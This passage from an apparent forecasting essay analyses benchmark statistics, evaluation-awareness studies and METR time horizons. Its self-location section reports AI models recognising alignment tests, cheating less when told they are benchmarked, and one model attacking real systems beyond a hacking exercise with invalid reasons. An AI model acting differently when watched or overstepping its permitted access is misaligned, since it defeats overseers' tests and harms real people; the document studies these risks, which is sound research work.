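- Can developers train one ability without the rest? They can probably do this with persuasion, since post-training has made even small models much more persuasive.
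- Does one ability require another? Drexler's translator suggests that a good world model doesn't require planning. It is less clear whether long projects require skill at persuasion, or how much a system has to know about itself to carry them out.
- Will someone combine the abilities anyway? This depends on companies and governments as much as on the models. If connected systems do long projects much better or more cheaply than people with tools, buyers will probably want them, and the abilities could end up together in use even if developers had trained every one of them separately.

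## Whether test scores reflect one ability or several

Forecasters now ask whether an AI model that does well on one test tends to do well on others, and why. Psychologists have long asked the same about people. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, and he proposed that a single general intelligence explained the pattern. Researchers have since applied the same statistics to AI by treating each model like a person taking a series of tests.

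Studies of AI models' test scores usually find a strong general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models. This gives limited support to the view that the four abilities will arrive together. Differences in scale alone can make scores correlate, as can mixing old and new models in one sample, and the tests in these studies don't cover two of the four abilities.

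### How the statistics work

Suppose that five models take four tests and get these invented scores:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Planning | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Maths scores have a correlation of 0.9 with both coding and planning scores, and coding and planning scores have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. But persuasion scores have a correlation of 0 with maths and only 0.1 with both coding and planning. Model A, for example, is the worst at maths but the second best at persuasion.

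Principal component analysis is a way of summarising such a table with fewer numbers. The researcher first rescales the tests so that each has a variance of 1 (variance measures how spread out the scores are), which makes the total variance 4. The next step is to find the weighted sum of the four scores that spreads the models out as much as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. For this table, it is

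0.59 × maths + 0.57 × coding + 0.57 × planning + 0.07 × persuasion

This sum is the first principal component. Its variance is 2.74 out of a total of 4, or 69%. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variance while being uncorrelated with the first. Here it accounts for 25% of the total and consists almost entirely of persuasion. Each component's weights form an eigenvector of the correlation matrix, and its variance is the corresponding eigenvalue.

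Without the persuasion test, the first component of the other three tests would account for 91% of the variance, and the same models would appear to differ in little except one general ability.

Factor analysis starts from a hypothesis about what produces the scores. With one factor, the hypothesis is

score of model *m* on test *i* = loading of test *i* × factor of model *m* + error

The factor is a hidden quantity that varies between models, and a test's loading is how strongly its scores depend on that quantity. The error covers whatever is peculiar to one test, such as a confusing answer format. If the errors are unrelated and the scores are on a common scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. The researcher looks for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations, and adds more factors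 if one isn't enough.

Principal component analysis has no error term, so its components include variance specific to individual tests. Factor analysts often report a factor's share of only the variance that tests have in common, so percentages from the two methods are not strictly comparable.

Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep, and different rules give different answers. Under one common rule, parallel analysis, they generate random tables of the same size as the real one and keep only the factors that are larger than those from the random tables. These methods don't explain why scores move together. The cause could be one shared ability, many overlapping skills, or the same training data.

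### From three factors to one

The early studies disagreed about the number of factors. According to Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), the first was by Burnell and colleagues (2023), who analysed 29 language models released between June 2021 and January 2023. They found three factors, which they labelled comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension was the largest, accounting for 33% of the shared variance. The sample was small, the statistical fit was poor by the usual standards, and comprehension was moderately correlated with the other two factors.

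Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed test scores from 591 models. They tried to group the tests by abilities that psychologists distinguish in humans, such as quantitative knowledge and fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), but could not get an acceptable fit. The scores did fit a structure with a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

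Later studies with newer models have mostly found one factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. All ten benchmarks had high loadings on it, from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

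Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed public leaderboard data from July 2026 for the 96 model configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or require a series of actions with software tools. If such work drew on a separate ability, these four might have formed their own factor, but they did not under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance.

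One factor did not capture everything, though. When Zhu predicted each of the four work benchmarks from the other eleven, a single average score explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained slightly more, 81%. The single score did better when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, but those methods fitted the data less well.

Correlations between pairs of tests support the same conclusion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ranked models on 15 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's maths score therefore predicts its coding performance nearly as well as it predicts its performance on another maths test.

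Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives the most interesting sign of a second dimension. The first principal component accounted for about half of the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight. The second component was only just larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer, doing simulated office work and running a factory in a video game, but relatively bad at understanding video and solving the hardest maths problems. The component was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI.

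Epoch AI suspected that Anthropic had made its models this way on purpose by concentrating on coding agents. If so, a developer can improve a model's performance on these practical tasks somewhat beyond its other abilities by working on them. This matters for the four abilities because these tasks are the closest thing in the data to long-horizon planning. However, the general component still accounts for much more of the differences between models.

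An ability can also be almost unrelated to the general factor, even when that factor is large. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a visual puzzle test that involved completing a grid of shapes. Scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, though the comparison included at most ten models, so the true correlation could be much higher.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

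If one dimension accounts for most of the differences, giving each model a single score is convenient. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this, using an approach from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The main difficulty is that hardly any models have been tested on the same set of benchmarks. Old models were never run on the new benchmarks, and developers rarely run new models on old benchmarks.

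Exam boards face a similar problem when they compare students who sat different papers, and the index borrows their solution, which is to estimate the ability of the students and the difficulty of the papers together. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. To fix the scale, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

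For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an index of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%. A model needs to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not a model's release date or the computation used to train it, so any rise in the index comes from the scores. However, the calculation does assume that there is only one kind of capability. The formula has a single C for each model, so a model that was very good at coding and very bad at science would get a middling index and large errors between its predicted and actual scores. The best evidence for the assumption is that these errors are usually small. In an earlier version with 39 benchmarks, Epoch AI found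 that the index reproduced models' actual scores very well. Forecasters have also used the index to predict the length of tasks that models can complete.

Another approach gives each model four abilities instead of one, with each benchmark drawing on them in different proportions. It predicts missing scores better, but the table of results is so sparse that many different sets of four abilities fit it about equally well. A mostly stable answer requires added assumptions, such as that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. The four abilities then correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-and-answer tests. Practical tasks again appear partly separate, but here that result depends on the added assumptions as well as the scores.

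### Model size and release date

Kearns argued that the general factor is a proxy for scale. He analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 types of problem from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that includes tasks such as spotting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. An ordinary factor analysis produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance. The number of parameters in a model (the internal numbers that training adjusts) accounted for 47% of the differences in that factor.

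He then let model size influence each ability directly and replaced the usual straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, which is flat near the level of random guessing and near a perfect score. With these changes, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. One covered simple counting and parsing, another covered logic, sarcasm and common sense, and the smallest covered keeping track of things over several steps. Kearns concluded that the general factor had been an illusion.

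His results don't really support this. He also tried the S-shaped curve without any information about size, and got nearly the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. So the dominant factor broke up mostly because of the curve. When he subtracted the effect of size from every score, the average correlation between tasks only fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Among models of the same size, those that did well at one task still tended to do well at others. Some of the remaining correlation may still come from scale, because the number of parameters doesn't reflect how much data and computation were used in training.

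Release date causes a similar problem. Imagine that newer models are better at everything, but that among models from the same year, skill at maths is unrelated to skill at persuasion. Let B be the variance in scores between years and W the variance within a year, and suppose both are the same for the two tests. The correlation across all the models is then

B / (B + W)

If B is four times W, the correlation is 0.8, even though it is zero within every single year.

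Epoch AI warned that this affects its own correlations. For instance, one test of how long a task models can complete includes results for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. For models released within a few months of each other, the ranking may differ from one benchmark to another.

One remedy is to estimate the score expected from a model's release date and analyse only how far its actual score differs. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this for 19 models on five benchmarks, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the largest factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range for the change ran from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. In both studies, parallel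 analysis still supported exactly one factor after the adjustment. Release date therefore seems to inflate the general factor but not fully explain it.

Krakauer also asked whether the general factor has been getting weaker. He split models by release date and analysed each group on the same four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
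| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

He thought that models were becoming more specialised, partly because some now reasoned at length before answering. This is plausible, but the figures are very weak evidence for it. With only four models and four tests, even random scores would often produce a first component that explained more than half of the variance. Scores on some of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum by then, so they differed little between models. Zhu got 79% with harder benchmarks and more recent models, which is no sign that the general factor has since broken down.

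### What a forecaster needs

Much of this arguably doesn't matter to a forecaster, who can rely on correlated scores as long as their common cause, such as scale, keeps operating. Adjusting for release date may even discard information the forecaster needs, since the trend over time, as Zhu notes, "contains real progress".

The adjusted figures are more useful for comparing models of about the same age. A laboratory whose new model has unusually good maths scores may want to know whether to expect unusually good planning too, and it could not infer this from a correlation produced mainly by the passage of time.

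Whether the common cause will last depends partly on what it is. Epoch AI described two possibilities, which match two of the arguments for joint arrival. In a "deep" world, one capacity drives all the abilities. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, but developers build them all because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

In a contingent world, an ability could stall as soon as developers stopped paying to improve it, so a forecast based on the general trend would be wrong for any ability that nobody wanted to buy. Epoch took the Claude component as slight evidence that we live in such a world. It thought developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, but conceded that training on one kind of task might still help with others.

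Even in a deep world, the abilities could arrive at different times. Suppose that the frontier of the Epoch index rises by g points a year. The time between models reaching 50% on one benchmark and reaching 50% on a harder one is

(D_2 − D_1) / g

Suppose a single capability explains every score and rises 10 points a year. Two abilities with difficulties of 140 and 160 would still appear two years apart. Something like this happened in Kearns's data, where simple counting and parsing appeared in smaller models, while keeping track of things over several steps was mostly present in the largest ones. A forecaster who accepts the general factor can therefore use one trend for all the abilities, but still needs to estimate how difficult each one is.

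### Which of the four abilities the tests cover

All of this applies only to abilities that somebody has tested. The benchmarks behind these studies cover the four abilities very unevenly:

| Ability | Closest tests |
|---|---|
| Self-location | None |
| Long-horizon planning | Long software tasks, simulated office work, freelance projects |
| World-model maintenance | Puzzles about tracking objects, some video games |
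| Persuasion | None that measures an effect on people |

Long-horizon planning has the best benchmark coverage. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks behind the current index, several of which involve long practical tasks. Scores on such tasks mostly follow the general factor, with some signs of a separate dimension. The evidence is thinner for world-model maintenance. Tracking a few objects through a short puzzle requires a model to update its beliefs about their positions, but that is much easier than noticing, three weeks into a project, that a supplier has gone out of business.

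Neither the index nor the ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed include a test of self-location or of persuading people. Some benchmarks on Zhu's leaderboard have models deal with simulated customers, but they score whether the model completes the task, not whether it changes a real person's opinion. The general factor therefore provides no direct evidence about either ability. For persuasion, at least, direct experiments have found only a weak link with scale, which is a reason to doubt that it will follow the general factor just because other abilities have.

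*AGC-Bench* (2026) reports the scores of 83 models on creative tasks from six domains. One factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance, and for 76.8% after the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning. So the creative tasks had a good deal in common that reasoning scores did not explain. The researchers did not control for scale or release date, which could account for some of what was left. But the result shows why finding one factor in each of two sets of tests isn't enough to conclude that it is the same factor.

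A proper check would test the same models, ideally of similar age and scale, on the standard benchmarks, a set of self-location tests and a persuasion experiment with human participants. In the invented table at the start of this section, adding the persuasion scores cut the first component's share of the variance from 91% to 69%. Nobody knows whether adding real persuasion scores would have the same effect.

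## Self-location: whether a model knows what and where it is

The benchmarks behind the general factor don't test self-location, so evidence about it has to come from experiments designed to test it. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) explains this kind of knowledge with a story in which the actor Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads a newspaper article about Brad Pitt. He now knows some facts about Brad Pitt, but not that he is Brad Pitt. If the article mentions that Pitt must take a medicine every day, he won't look for it until it occurs to him that he might be Pitt.

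A language model can be trained on hundreds of papers about how developers test such models and still not apply that information to itself.

Risk arguments depend on this knowledge because a system can't plan around its own shutdown or training without it, as in Yudkowsky's off-switch example. Berglund and colleagues were especially worried that a model could recognise a safety test, remember from its training data how the test works, pass it on the first attempt, and then behave differently in real use. They noted that this is most dangerous in a model that also has bad goals and can plan long-term.

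### The parts of self-location

Self-location includes a model's ability to know that it is a model, to know how developers build and test such models, and to recognise which stage it is in, such as training, testing or real use. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It might know that it is an AI system but little about how its developers trained it, or know how training and testing work without being able to tell which is happening.

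Berglund and colleagues described two ways a model might learn what and where it is. In its main training, it reads about AI companies, their models and the hardware they run on. As its picture of the world gets more detailed, the model might eventually learn which model it is and who made it as a by-product. Or developers might teach it these facts in post-training by rewarding it for accurate statements about itself. In the first case, self-location should improve with scale, while in the second it depends more on what developers choose to teach. They didn't know which would matter more, but thought that models like GPT-3 had at best weak situational awareness before post-training.

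They also tested whether models can act on a fact from training that the prompt doesn't mention, an ability that self-location would draw on. They trained models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One description said that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and another said that Pangolin answers in German. They then asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. A model passed if it replied in German, although the prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German.

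The models failed when the training data simply repeated each description. They did much better when it included 300 rewordings of each, and larger versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 did better than smaller ones. Linking two facts, as in the Pangolin example, remained harder than using one. This is some evidence that an ingredient of self-location improves with scale, but the models were imitating a chatbot described in their training data, so it isn't evidence that they located themselves.

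### Two studies of model size

Later work has focused on evaluation awareness, which is easier to test because researchers know which prompts came from tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported that this awareness increases with model size according to a simple law. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used nearly the same method on other models and found no such law.

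Both studies looked for a signal inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. The researchers started with 203 pairs of made-up prompts, using questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" One prompt in each pair had an answer that fits a test, and the other had an answer that fits real use. For each layer, they calculated

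*v* = average activations for test answers − average activations for real-use answers

and rescaled *v* to a length of 1. This is a simple kind of probe, a tool for reading information from activations. They then took 400 new prompts, half from tests and half from ordinary use, and gave each one the score

score = average over the prompt of (activations · *v*)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

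Both studies used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the scores separate the two kinds of prompt. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt of the other. For example, suppose three test prompts score 1, 2 and 5, and three real ones score 3, 4 and 6. The real prompt scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of a real and a test prompt, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, while 1 and 0 both mean perfect separation, with the order reversed at 0.

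Chaudhary and colleagues studied models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters. For each model they took the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5, and concluded that this distance follows a power law:

distance from 0.5 = *k* × (number of parameters)^*a*

where *k* and *a* are constants. Each doubling in size would then multiply the distance by the same factor. This can't continue forever, because the distance can't exceed 0.5, but it could still be a useful guide for the next few generations of models.

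The evidence for the law is thin. It covers five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 but only one or two from each of the other families, so much of the trend compares models that differ in more than size. The largest Gemma model didn't fit its family's pattern. One OpenAI model's signal was also much stronger with its default prompt format than with two alternatives. Most importantly, the researchers left out Alibaba's Qwen models, whose signal did not grow with size. They suspected that these models' training data included benchmark questions.

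Manek included Qwen and sampled the families more densely, with 11 models in all. He also asked each model directly whether each prompt was more likely to come from a test or from real use:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Highest probe AUROC | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| | 3 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| | 7 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| | 14 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
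| | 32 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| | 9 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| | 27 | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| | 3 | 0.694 | 51.5% |

The AUROC falls steadily with model size in Gemma 2, while in Qwen 2.5 it rises, falls and partly recovers. The strongest signal is in one of the smallest models. With 400 prompts, the sampling error of each AUROC is roughly 0.025, so chance could explain the gap between the two largest Qwen models but is unlikely to explain the decline in Gemma.

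Manek tested whether Qwen had memorised the prompts by giving the models the first 60% of some prompts and comparing their continuations with the real endings. He also measured whether these prompts were more predictable to the models than similar ones. He found no sign of memorisation in either check, which weakens the case for leaving Qwen out.

The two studies contradict each other less directly than their conclusions suggest. The only family they share is Qwen 2.5, and there they agree that the signal doesn't simply grow with size. They also score layers differently. Manek reported the highest AUROC of any layer, so a layer that ranked the prompts almost perfectly in reverse would count as a strong signal under Chaudhary and colleagues' method but not under his. If the larger Gemma 2 models have such layers, part of their decline is an artefact of the scoring. But their direct answers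 also got worse, which is a reason to take the decline seriously.

I don't expect either study to help much with forecasting frontier models, though, because it isn't clear that the probe measures anything like self-location.

 

In Qwen 2.5 14B, for instance, the strongest signal came from the input to the first of the model's 48 layers, before the model had combined any words. At that point a probe can detect little except vocabulary. The signal could therefore come from the two sets of prompts using different words, which is a simpler explanation than Manek's suggestion that larger models might represent the difference between tests and real use more abstractly.

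Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned format, such as multiple-choice options, or details that looked artificial. In models with around 12 billion, this fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved remembering a particular benchmark or working out the purpose of the prompt. A model's explanation may not match what produced its answer. But if the pattern is right, a small model that reacts strongly to multiple-choice options could score higher than a larger one that has some idea of why people test models.

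### When the signal and the answer disagree

Qwen 2.5 3B has one of the highest AUROCs in Manek's table, but it did slightly worse than chance when he asked it directly.

A probe can detect information in a model that has no effect on what the model writes, just as a blood test can detect dehydration before a person feels thirsty.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, whereas an answer requires a cut-off. A model could rank every test prompt above every real one and still call every prompt a test, which would give it an AUROC of 1 and an accuracy of 50%. A model may also struggle with the format of the question. Llama 3.2 1B, which had the strongest signal, gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts.

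Even a correct answer would be little evidence of self-location, because Manek asked about prompts given to "an AI assistant". A model can classify prompts given to another system without knowing anything about its own situation, just as Pitt can answer questions about the man in the newspaper.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined whether models mention being in a test without being asked. In all six models, a probe could tell test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Another AI model graded their responses to test prompts from 0 (no sign of evaluation awareness) to 3 (changing strategy because of it). At least 93.9% of each model's responses got 0. The correlation between the internal signal and the grade was below 0.19 in every model, although with so many zeros there was little variation to predict.

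The signal can still affect what a model writes. When the researchers pushed activations in the test direction, the average grade rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points, depending on the model. Both a model's silence about a test and a strong probe signal are therefore only weak evidence of whether it has recognised the test.

### Frontier models in late 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some frontier models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

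These models are thinking about their own situation, which is much closer to self-location than anything in the studies of small models. But the 96% figure shows how often Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility in one set of tests, not how well it can tell tests from real use. For that we would also need to know how often it raises the possibility when nobody is testing it. If *h* is the share of tests in which it does so and *f* is the share of real uses, then treating this as a yes-or-no signal gives

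AUROC = (1 + *h* − *f*) / 2

With *h* at 0.96, the AUROC would be 0.955 if the model also suspected a test in 5% of real uses, but only 0.53 if it did so in 90% of them. In the second case, the model would suspect a test almost as often in real use as in actual tests. The figure also doesn't show whether the model believed it was in a test, or whether the thought changed its behaviour.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether models would sabotage safety research, separately examined whether models tend to suspect a test and whether they can recognise one. To test the ability to recognise one, AISI compared records of simulated tasks with records of its staff's real use of a coding agent. It also found that models considered that they might be in a test far less often when the simulation was more realistic. A figure like 96% therefore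 depends on the test as well as the model.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether its models act differently when they suspect they are being tested. During automated audits, its investigators use tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the behaviour changed, or by how much. A transcript could score 6 whether the model was more careful or merely formatted its answers differently.

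In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable models a task on which they sometimes cheat, with and without an opening line that called it part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7% of attempts, but cheating by Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The line told the models they were being tested, so they only had to apply that information to themselves. peralice called the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task, but the difference between two neighbouring versions is large.

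A model that suspects it is being tested may still not know where it is. In July 2026, AISI gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network and access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were part of the simulation.

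The model was right that it was in a test but wrong about where the test ended. Poor self-location may not be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It may have known this and failed to act on it, or found a convenient reason to ignore it.

In four other incidents, people made the initial mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Even a highly capable model can be wrong about where it is if its information is wrong.

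### How forecastable self-location is

The parts of self-location need different forecasts. Knowledge of how developers build and test models is ordinary technical knowledge, so it should improve along with other knowledge, and a general capability trend is a reasonable guide. Developers can directly teach a model that it is a model. Post-training also seems to improve evaluation awareness. In two Olmo models, Heidari and colleagues found that a probe could separate tests from real use after the main training, and did so better after the first stage of post-training.

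Recognising the present stage is harder to forecast because it depends on how realistic testers make their tests. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model's expected score depends on its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. A maths benchmark's difficulty stays the same, but testers can make their simulations more realistic as models improve. If a test were identical to real use, no model could tell them apart, however capable. Evaluation awareness could therefore rise or fall while general capability kept growing.

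Nobody has yet shown how closely self-location follows general capability. Anthropic's audit figures are highest for a recent, very capable model, but they cover only four models from one developer, which may differ in post-training as well as capability. The small-model studies establish no dependable scaling law and include no models above 70 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Better evidence would come from testing many frontier models on matched samples of tests and real use, and comparing their accuracy at telling the two apart with their general capability scores.

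Despite this uncertainty, self-location is unlikely to be the ability that delays APS systems, because a system may need only a little of it to make plans about its own shutdown or training, and frontier models already reason about whether someone is testing them. It is much less certain when models will reliably recognise realistic tests, which some safety cases assume they cannot do.

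## Long-horizon planning

Weak planning is more likely to delay AI risk than weak self-location, since a model that loses track of its task after an hour isn't much of a threat by itself. Planning is also easier to test, because anyone can give a model a long task and see whether it finishes.

The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. By METR's measurements, time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year and had reached about a working week by November 2026. This is strong evidence about models' ability to complete long software tasks with clear goals, but much weaker evidence about their ability to plan in general.

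### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) with 170 tasks, and later expanded the set to 228. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each comes with instructions and a program that scores the result. One task, training a simple classifier, takes a person about 45 minutes.

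METR first pays professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. A task typically gets about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

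Each model then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, α reflects how capable the model is, and β is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the left-hand side equals 0, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it equals ln 4, or about 1.39.

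According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours and its 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the two horizons are 2.37 doublings apart, so β is 1.39 / 2.37, or about 0.59. The model would then have a 91% chance of success on a one-hour task, which is four doublings below 16 hours, and a 32% chance on a 40-hour task, which is 1.32 doublings above it.

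The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. Tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

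### How errors compound

If a task has *n* steps that must all succeed, and a model gets each step right with probability *r*, independently of the others, then the model completes the task with probability *r*ⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. The number of steps it can complete half the time is ln 0.5 / ln *r*.

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
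|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 |

Halving a model's error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task it can manage. Somebody using the model for one step at a time would hardly notice an improvement from 99% to 99.5% accuracy, but it could turn a half-day horizon into a full day. Time horizons can therefore grow exponentially without any dramatic change in the models, as long as error rates keep halving at a steady pace. This fits METR's 2025 observation that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps.

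The arithmetic is too simple, though. It implies that every model's 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon, but for Mythos Preview the ratio was at least 5.2. This is probably because some tasks contain a step that the model can't do. GPT-5, for example, failed all six attempts at some tasks and succeeded in all six at others of similar length, which would be rare if its failures were independent slips.

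Agents can also correct their mistakes. In software, many mistakes produce an error message and are easy to undo, so a model with a fairly high error rate can still finish. A system trying to gain power without anyone noticing would have fewer second chances, because a single mistake might lead people to shut it down. For such a plan, a 50% horizon is too generous a measure. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which it says would require many more tasks. (Extending the Mythos Preview curve that far gives about four minutes, but the data can't support such an extrapolation.)

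### From minutes to a working week

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (new set of tasks) | about a working week | |

METR's 2025 study found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that the doubling time fell from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

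By then the tasks were becoming too easy. Only five of the 228 were 16 hours or longer, so METR warned that measurements in that range were unstable and declined to give precise figures for it. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

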